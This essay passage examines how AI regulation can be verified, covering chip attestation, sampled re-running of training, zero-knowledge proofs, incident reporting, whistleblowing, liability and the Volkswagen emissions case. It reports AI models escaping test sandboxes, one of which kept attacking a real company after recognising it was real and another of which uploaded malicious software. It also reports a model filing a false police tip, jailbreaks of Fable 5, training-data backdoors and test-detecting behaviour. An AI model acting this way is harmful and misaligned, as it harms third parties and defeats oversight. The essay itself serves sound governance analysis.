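Nvidia's H100 already supports a basic form of attestation. Nvidia builds a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts, it checks that Nvidia has signed its basic software, and it can then issue a signed report of what it is running. Another computer can check the signature to confirm that the report came from a genuine chip. Companies that rent chips use this to protect their data from the owner of the data centre.

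A regulator would want to know more, such as how many operations went into a particular model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a second processor that would issue a signed receipt for each piece of work. This processor and the AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure, and all data entering or leaving the chip would pass through the processor. The processor could combine many receipts into one claim, such as "this model took fewer than 10^26 operations", without showing the regulator any code or data. If the receipts accounted for everything a company's chips had done, they could also prove that the chips had not done a particular kind of work. One unsolved problem is that the results of computing done elsewhere could enter the system as apparent training data. Synthetic data causes a similar difficulty under the EU's guidelines.

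*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates both this design and the attestation of AI workloads as needing research. Citing earlier work, it reports that the chips' protected mode is limited to one chip at a time, with wider support planned, whereas frontier training uses thousands. The owner can also attack the chip physically. It argues that imperfect protection is enough if cheating costs a company more than complying, and if a government's attack leaves traces that inspectors can find. That standard is reasonable for attacks on individual chips, because even a government would struggle to alter thousands of them one by one. It is less reassuring for a flaw planted at the factory, which every chip would have.

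### Re-running part of a training run

An inspector can check a training run by repeating parts of it, chosen at random. During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and logs the data and settings it used between them. It then gives the inspector hashes of the whole log, so that it can't change the log later without her noticing. She chooses which segments to check only after she has the hashes. For each one, she loads the checkpoint at the start, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

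If a share f of the logged segments is false and she checks k of them at random, her chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

With f at 1 per cent and k at 300, this is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95.

The number of checks she needs hardly depends on the length of the run, but it rises sharply as the share of false segments falls. In a log of 100,000 segments, 300 checks repeat only 0.3 per cent of the training. If 0.1 per cent of the segments are false, those 300 checks have only a 26 per cent chance of catching one, and she needs about 3,000 to get back to 95 per cent.

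The calculation assumes that the developer cannot predict which segments the inspector will choose and that a false segment always fails when she re-runs it. It also assumes that the log is complete, because she cannot choose a segment that the developer left out. Suppose a developer trains one model honestly and another in secret on different chips. In the first model's log, f is zero, so all 300 checks pass. To find the second model, the inspector has to use the inventory and the power readings to look for computing that isn't accounted for in the log.

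Repeating a training step exactly is also hard. Computers round the results of their calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and different chips add in different orders. If an inspector tolerates small differences, a cheat could accumulate small changes without being caught. Two demonstrations in the autumn of 2026 avoided this problem for small models.

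In September, Gensyn released Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, together with its training data, its code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how anyone can repeat any step of the model's main training on several makes of chip, including ordinary computer processors, and get exactly the same result. Making training repeatable in this way made it about five times slower than a well-optimised version. At that rate, the 64-day run of the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would take 320 days.

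Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check different steps until together they have covered the whole run. They need full coverage because a sample could miss a few altered examples, and those can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour. The run had roughly 85,000 steps, so 300 random checks would have about a 0.35 per cent chance of hitting a single altered step.

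Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, tested sampling of training steps in fine-tuning that a customer pays another company to do. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters for 100 steps and planted three violations, such as a false figure in the log. The auditing program drew ten steps at random, with extra weight on those whose reported figures looked unusual, and found a violation on its eighth check. The audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training. Making the training repeatable and keeping the records slowed it down by 13 to 50 per cent. This slowdown was far smaller than for Open-1B, but the auditor needed the same type of chip and the same software as the company.

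In further tests on a smaller model, focusing on unusual figures cut audit time by 49 and 67 per cent for one kind of cheating, but increased it by 38 per cent for another kind that left the figures looking normal.

Both demonstrations came after the taxonomy rated the method "needs research", and they make it look closer to practical use than that rating suggests. But they are tiny compared with a frontier training run. Reinforcement learning adds a further difficulty because the model generates much of its own data during training, so the developer can't commit to that data in advance.

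### Proof without disclosure

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing what went into it. The developer first publishes a code that commits it to one set of weights. When the model later gives an answer, the developer also produces a proof that the answer came from those weights, and the regulator can check the proof without seeing the weights. A regulator that had tested a model could use such proofs to confirm that customers were getting the same model. Without them, an auditor has to take this largely on trust.

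Producing the proofs takes far more computing than the work they cover. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that their system could prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters in just under 15 minutes. A chip normally finishes the pass itself in seconds at most. Training involves vastly more calculation than a single pass. Shavit considered these proofs too inefficient for large training runs, so he proposed re-running samples instead. Xia and colleagues cite newer systems that produce proofs for fine-tuning, a much smaller job.

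A proof also covers only the calculation its designers specified. Kimpson and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which a "hollow" model could pass such proofs with little computation, which makes them poor evidence of how much computing a machine has done. A proof also can't make up for a bad test, because it could confirm a model's low score but not that the testers had drawn out its full ability.

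### Seeing enough without seeing too much

Inspectors have to see enough to confirm that a country is complying, but what they see can put that country in danger. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control. In one of their cases, Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors who could look anywhere for banned weapons could also learn how Iraq protected its leaders and remaining forces, and Iraq's government feared its enemies would use this knowledge to attack. If any inspection that could confirm compliance would also reveal too much to be safe, governments will prefer no agreement.

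The trade-off is especially sharp in AI because an inspector, unlike someone counting missiles, might be able to copy a model's weights and leave with the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that re-running requires access to code, which could become as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. Even a sensor outside the chip can reveal too much. Kimpson and colleagues note that researchers have worked out the design of models from the magnetic signals that chips give off.

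The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says the ideal scheme would prove compliance while keeping both sides' most important secrets safe. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), by the same group and its collaborators, examines five families of possible agreements. To protect secrets, Shavit proposes a small cluster of computers trusted by both sides and disconnected from the outside world. The developer would load its records there, and the inspector would learn only whether the records matched the hashes and whether the training had followed the rules.

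Both sides would still have to trust the cluster's chips. That would be difficult for the United States and China, because American companies design most of the best chips and China's internet regulator has challenged Nvidia over the security of one of its chips. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers as one of the severe security problems with relying on features inside chips.

The problem is milder within one country. A company could lose trade secrets, but it doesn't have to fear a military attack by the government inspecting it, and it can't withdraw from a law as a government can from a treaty. Officials already handle trade secrets in other industries, and the European Commission can demand a model's source code. A regulator could re-run samples on its own machines at the developer's site, so no weights or data left the building. Domestic law could therefore use this method well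 before rival governments agreed to it.

The United States and China don't appear to have begun arguing about inspections. Axios reported that after a summit in September 2026, the US announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents. The two countries discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), reports that President Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said that AI should stay "always under human control". Voice of America reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, though no written statement from the talks included it. None of these accounts mentions inspection terms.

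The commitment Bessent described would be among the hardest to verify. Chip records can't show whether an officer considered a recommendation or simply approved it, and armed forces are the organisations least likely to admit foreign inspectors. A limit on the largest training runs would be much easier to verify with the available methods, because such runs need thousands of chips for months.

Even for that kind of limit, the strongest methods are years away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the necessary features, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. If the companies started now, the features would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Governments that wanted an agreement sooner would have to rely mainly on site visits, power readings, their intelligence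 agencies and employees willing to report a violation.

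## Rules that work without proof of safety in advance

Governments can regulate AI without waiting for new chips, because much of the law already governs conduct that nobody can fully monitor. The US Internal Revenue Service audits well under 1 per cent of individual tax returns, yet Americans pay about 85 per cent of the tax they owe voluntarily and on time. If tax law can work with so few audits, the verification gap in AI law may matter less than it seems.

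Law can do without constant monitoring, but it works much better when evidence comes from someone other than the person it binds. The Internal Revenue Service estimates that people fail to report about 1 per cent of their wages, which employers report separately, but about 55 per cent of income that nobody else reports.

Four legal tools could bind AI developers without requiring the state to prove in advance that a model is dangerous, though each still depends on some form of verification.

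| Device | What the state need not prove in advance | What somebody must still verify |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof on the developer | That the model is dangerous | That the developer's evidence is genuine and meets a standard |
| Incident reporting | That an incident will happen | That the company looks for incidents and reports them all |
| Whistleblower protection | Where a breach is likely | That the employee's account is true |
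| Liability and insurance | How much care is enough | What caused the harm, and whether the company can pay |

### Making the developer prove its case

Since 1962, American drug makers have had to show through controlled trials that a drug works before selling it. If the evidence is unclear, the drug stays off the market. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer may release a model whose risks are unclear as long as it publishes the required documents.

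In June 2026 the US government held back models from two developers, although no law required either company to prove that its model was safe. On June 2, President Trump had signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directed agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for early access. Under the framework, developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a highly capable model before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing.

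Anthropic released a new model in two versions on June 9. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The order was an export control and did not rely on the June 2 executive order. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

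According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific reasons. The concern was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had it find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried, including several weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day.

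Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which called this the first such request before a launch. On June 26, OpenAI gave access to around 20 companies. It described the limit as voluntary but said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI made the model generally available on July 9, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

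Dean Ball, a former Trump White House staffer who states that he does not speak for OpenAI, criticised these decisions in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. He argued that the government had created a licensing system in which nobody, including the officials running it, knew what a company had to do to get a licence. He expected the government to refuse every request for general release until a standard existed. He thought delay costs developers a lot of money, because they recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before rivals catch up. He also thought developers need large-scale public use to improve their safeguards.

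Ball's prediction was too pessimistic, since both companies had general approval within weeks. His criticism of the missing standard holds up better, because outsiders can't tell whether the models became safe enough, the officials changed their minds, or the commercial pressure grew too strong. Anthropic reports that government testers found both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong, which makes it harder to see what standard the new filter had to meet.

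The government then wrote a framework but shared the details only with selected companies. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" (Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October (Conner (2026), *The Many Open Questions*). By then the White House had also signed its accord with six companies, an arrangement the president called "self-policing" (Crowell & Moring (2026), *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*). Under the accord, a committee of each company's board will review compliance, with a meeting planned by the end of January 2027 (Channel NewsAsia (2026), *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

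Placing the burden of proof on the developer changes who bears the consequences of uncertainty but doesn't reduce it. If a safe model and one with a hidden objective produce the same test results, a regulator who demands proof of safety has to refuse both, while one who must prove danger has to allow both. Refusing both may be right when the possible harm is enormous, but it keeps useful models from hospitals and the people who defend computer networks.

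Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a way past any model's safeguards, so a rule should not require developers to prove that nobody can. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic proposes to score each bypass on how much it helps a user beyond what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could use it in an attack, and how easily others could find it. An outsider can check the first of these by trying the same task on other models, as Anthropic did. A regulator could then require a developer to show that known bypasses add little to what users can already do. Evidence can support that claim, though it is narrower than a claim that the model is safe.

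### What incident reports reveal

Incident reports cover events that have already happened, so they avoid much of the difficulty of predicting what a model will do. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its test records and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes incidents in which models were trying to find a secret hidden on another machine in a simulated network. The models were told they had no internet access, but Anthropic and Irregular, the company providing the simulation, had mistakenly left a connection open.

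Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It obtained passwords and access to several hundred rows of data, and continued after noting in its reasoning that the system was real. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

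A regulator could not have learned all this from a test score. The report identifies a cause that other companies can check for (a simulation with an open internet connection) and a behaviour that Anthropic can train against. It also offers some slight evidence that newer models stop more readily, though Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three cases.

The earliest break-ins happened in April, but Anthropic didn't look for them until July 23. It had reached two organisations by the time of its report, and neither had noticed anything. Without OpenAI's disclosure, these incidents might have stayed unknown. They also appear to fall outside SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, since nobody was hurt and the models did not deceive Anthropic.

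On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in and making purchases but not submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The tip went into the site's spam and never reached detectives.

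Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". The warning came 81 days after the tip, and Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72. If SB 53's 15-day deadline had applied, Anthropic would have met it, because the period begins at discovery. The 72-hour limit in New York and Illinois might have saved six days. Most of the delay came from weak monitoring, which a reporting deadline does not address.

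Weak monitoring can even make a company look safe. If a company has N incidents, notices a share m of them and reports a share h of those it notices, the regulator receives

N × m × h

reports. Suppose one developer has 10 incidents and notices 9, while another has 50 and notices 5. If both report everything they notice, the careless developer files 5 reports and the careful one 9. A regulator who punished companies according to the number of reports would encourage them to stop looking.

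Aviation offers a partial remedy. Since the 1970s, American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations have generally escaped penalties, unless the case involved an accident or a crime. An AI law could similarly be more lenient about incidents a company finds and reports quickly, while punishing failures to monitor. Officials would then have to check that the monitoring took place, which they can do from logs. After the July review, Anthropic built software that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. An inspector could test such software by staging a harmless escape attempt.

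Someone also has to verify the reports. In *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, Anderson (2026) notes another case in which a model submitted forms to a government website. Anthropic did not name the website, so outsiders can't investigate the case. For the break-ins, Anthropic signed an eight-week agreement that gave METR access to a wide range of transcripts and let employees share confidential information. That is a serious check, but Anthropic chose to allow it. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, wants reporting to be compulsory and backed by a power to investigate serious incidents (LawAI).

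### Employees who can see what happened

A company's staff already know much of what a regulator would struggle to find out. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied alleged fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that employees exposed 17 per cent of cases, while the financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, exposed 7 per cent.

SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents from retaliation and stops developers from using contracts to silence them. These staff may report to the Attorney General, federal authorities, or people within the company who have authority to deal with the problem. They are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if they don't believe it has broken SB 53.

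If an employee shows that reporting a problem contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and normally tell their directors about reports every quarter.

OpenAI's past contracts show why a ban on silencing staff is useful. In 2024 Vox reported that departing employees risked losing equity they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the practice. SB 53 would not protect all such criticism, because it does not cover disclosures to journalists. It also leaves out contractors and most engineers who don't work on these risks, although California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected violations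 to the government.

There is no public record yet of how often people have used SB 53's protection. The Attorney General must publish anonymised information about employees' reports each year from 2027. Connecticut passed its own protections for people working on frontier models in May 2026 (Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026)).

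Legal protection may not be enough to persuade employees to report wrongdoing. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 per cent of alleged frauds in health care, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, and 14 per cent elsewhere. SB 53 offers no reward. Even if California paid a whistleblower 30 per cent of the maximum fine for one violation, she would receive $300,000, which could be far less than the value of the company stock she would put at risk.

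Whistleblowers can expose conduct, such as a skipped test, but not a hidden objective that nobody in the company has found.

### Suing after harm has occurred

Liability lets a court judge a developer's care after something has gone wrong, so the court does not have to predict every way a model might fail. It can also compel the company to hand over documents and its staff to testify under oath. Several such cases had begun by autumn 2026. Parents sued OpenAI after their 19-year-old son died of an accidental overdose, arguing that ChatGPT-4o was defectively designed, and Florida's attorney general accused the company of deceptive practices. A nonprofit has also sued over the Hugging Face break-in, a lawsuit OpenAI says is "completely without merit".

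A claimant generally has to prove that the developer's conduct caused the harm. In the overdose case, conversation records may show what the model told the young man, but the parties can still dispute what he would have done without it. After a biological attack, investigators might never learn which model the attacker used. Even if they did, the developer could argue that textbooks or a rival's model offered the same help. Anthropic made a similar argument about the Amazon report when it showed that weaker models could repeat the demonstration. This defence can be fair, and a claimant would need the original model and careful tests to answer it.

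Even with proof, the harm may exceed everything the company owns. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Suppose a precaution lowers the chance of a disaster by Δ, the disaster would do harm H, the company's assets are worth W, and victims would win in court with probability c. The precaution saves society Δ × H on average, but it saves the company only

Δ × c × min(H, W).

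Suppose, with invented figures, that a $50 million precaution removes a 1-in-10,000 chance of $1 trillion in harm. The precaution is worth $100 million to society, but only $10 million to a company that has $100 billion in assets and would certainly lose in court. If victims had an even chance of winning, it would be worth $5 million to the company. A company that cared only about its own losses would not buy it, even under a strict liability law.

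Compulsory insurance can narrow that gap. American nuclear operators must buy private insurance and, after a major accident, pay into a shared fund. Together these provide about $16 billion. The law caps the operators' liability at roughly that amount, so the public still bears the risk of a worse accident. Congress accepted that arrangement in 1957 because private insurers would not cover the full risk.

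Insurance also gives someone outside the company a reason to inspect it. The Hartford Steam Boiler company began inspecting the boilers it insured in the 1860s because preventing explosions saved it money. Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn what made them dangerous, but nobody has comparable figures for AI catastrophes. In 2025, several large American insurers sought permission to exclude AI risks from some policies. Insurers can price ordinary claims, such as those from a faulty customer-service bot, much more easily than claims from a pandemic.

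To deter catastrophes, law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages when a model causes modest harm in a way that could easily have led to one. The added damages would cover the risk of harm too large for the developer to pay for. The proposal fits incidents such as the break-ins well, and it would make a developer pay before a catastrophe happened. But the court would have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been, which is the same figure that regulators cannot obtain before release.

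### What a $1 million fine leaves out

SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would do little to deter a large developer even if detection were certain. If a breach has only a 10 per cent chance of leading to that fine, the expected penalty is

0.1 × $1 million = $100,000.

In the earlier example, the developer gained $20 million by skipping safety tests, which is 200 times the expected fine. At the same rate of detection, compliance would pay only if a court found 200 separate violations and imposed the maximum fine for each.

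Companies also lose money in other ways when a breach becomes public. If X stands for lost customers, lawsuits and government restrictions, compliance pays when

p × (F + X) ≥ g.

With p at 10 per cent, F at $1 million and g at $20 million, X has to reach $199 million, which is plausible for a frontier developer. A company that earns $20 billion a year, a fifth of it from one model, would lose roughly $208 million in revenue if that model were off the market for 19 days, about as long as Fable 5 was unavailable. The threat of a suspension can therefore outweigh the fine by a factor of about 200.

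These losses are erratic, though. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 although the government had not accused it of breaking any law, while a company that broke its own framework in private might lose nothing. Publicity can also do the most harm to companies that look for their mistakes. The Philadelphia police criticised Anthropic because it told them about a tip they had not noticed, a criticism that a developer would have escaped if it never checked its logs.

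### Volkswagen and the outside test

Volkswagen's emissions fraud shows what large penalties can do when outsiders discover a breach years later. From the 2009 model year, the company sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test but reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. An AI model that behaves well only when it detects a test would pose much the same problem for regulators.

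Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy without seeing the software. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had hired them to test diesel cars on American roads using portable measuring equipment. In 2014 they reported that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW generally stayed within the limit.

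After outside testing exposed the problem, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a supposed repair, but California's regulators retested them and still found high emissions. Regulators put the burden of proof on the company by making clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models until it explained the results. This forced Volkswagen to admit the truth in September 2015.

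The affair eventually cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion worldwide in fines, compensation and other expenses, and some of its staff went to prison. If the company had expected to gain €2 billion from cheating (an invented figure), a 7 per cent chance of losing €30 billion would have been enough to outweigh the gain. But a huge penalty does little to deter people who don't expect it to affect them. Volkswagen's managers may have thought the chance of detection was lower than 7 per cent, or cared more about their own careers than about a cost the company might face years later.

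AI regulators would find parts of this case hard to repeat. The researchers could compare their readings with a legal limit in grams per mile, but no law sets a comparable limit on how often a model may deceive its users. The cars also stayed on the road, so officials could test them again. An AI developer can change a hosted model overnight, and then nobody outside the company has the version that misbehaved. Legislators could address this by requiring developers to keep a copy of every version they release or use widely inside the company, along with the records needed to run it.

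Volkswagen was also able to pay. One study estimated that the excess pollution from its American cars would cause about 59 early deaths, slightly above the number of casualties at which SB 53 treats a single incident as catastrophic. The harm built up over years, which gave researchers time to find it and regulators time to order the cars off the road. An attack using a new pathogen could kill far more people before anyone had identified the AI model involved.
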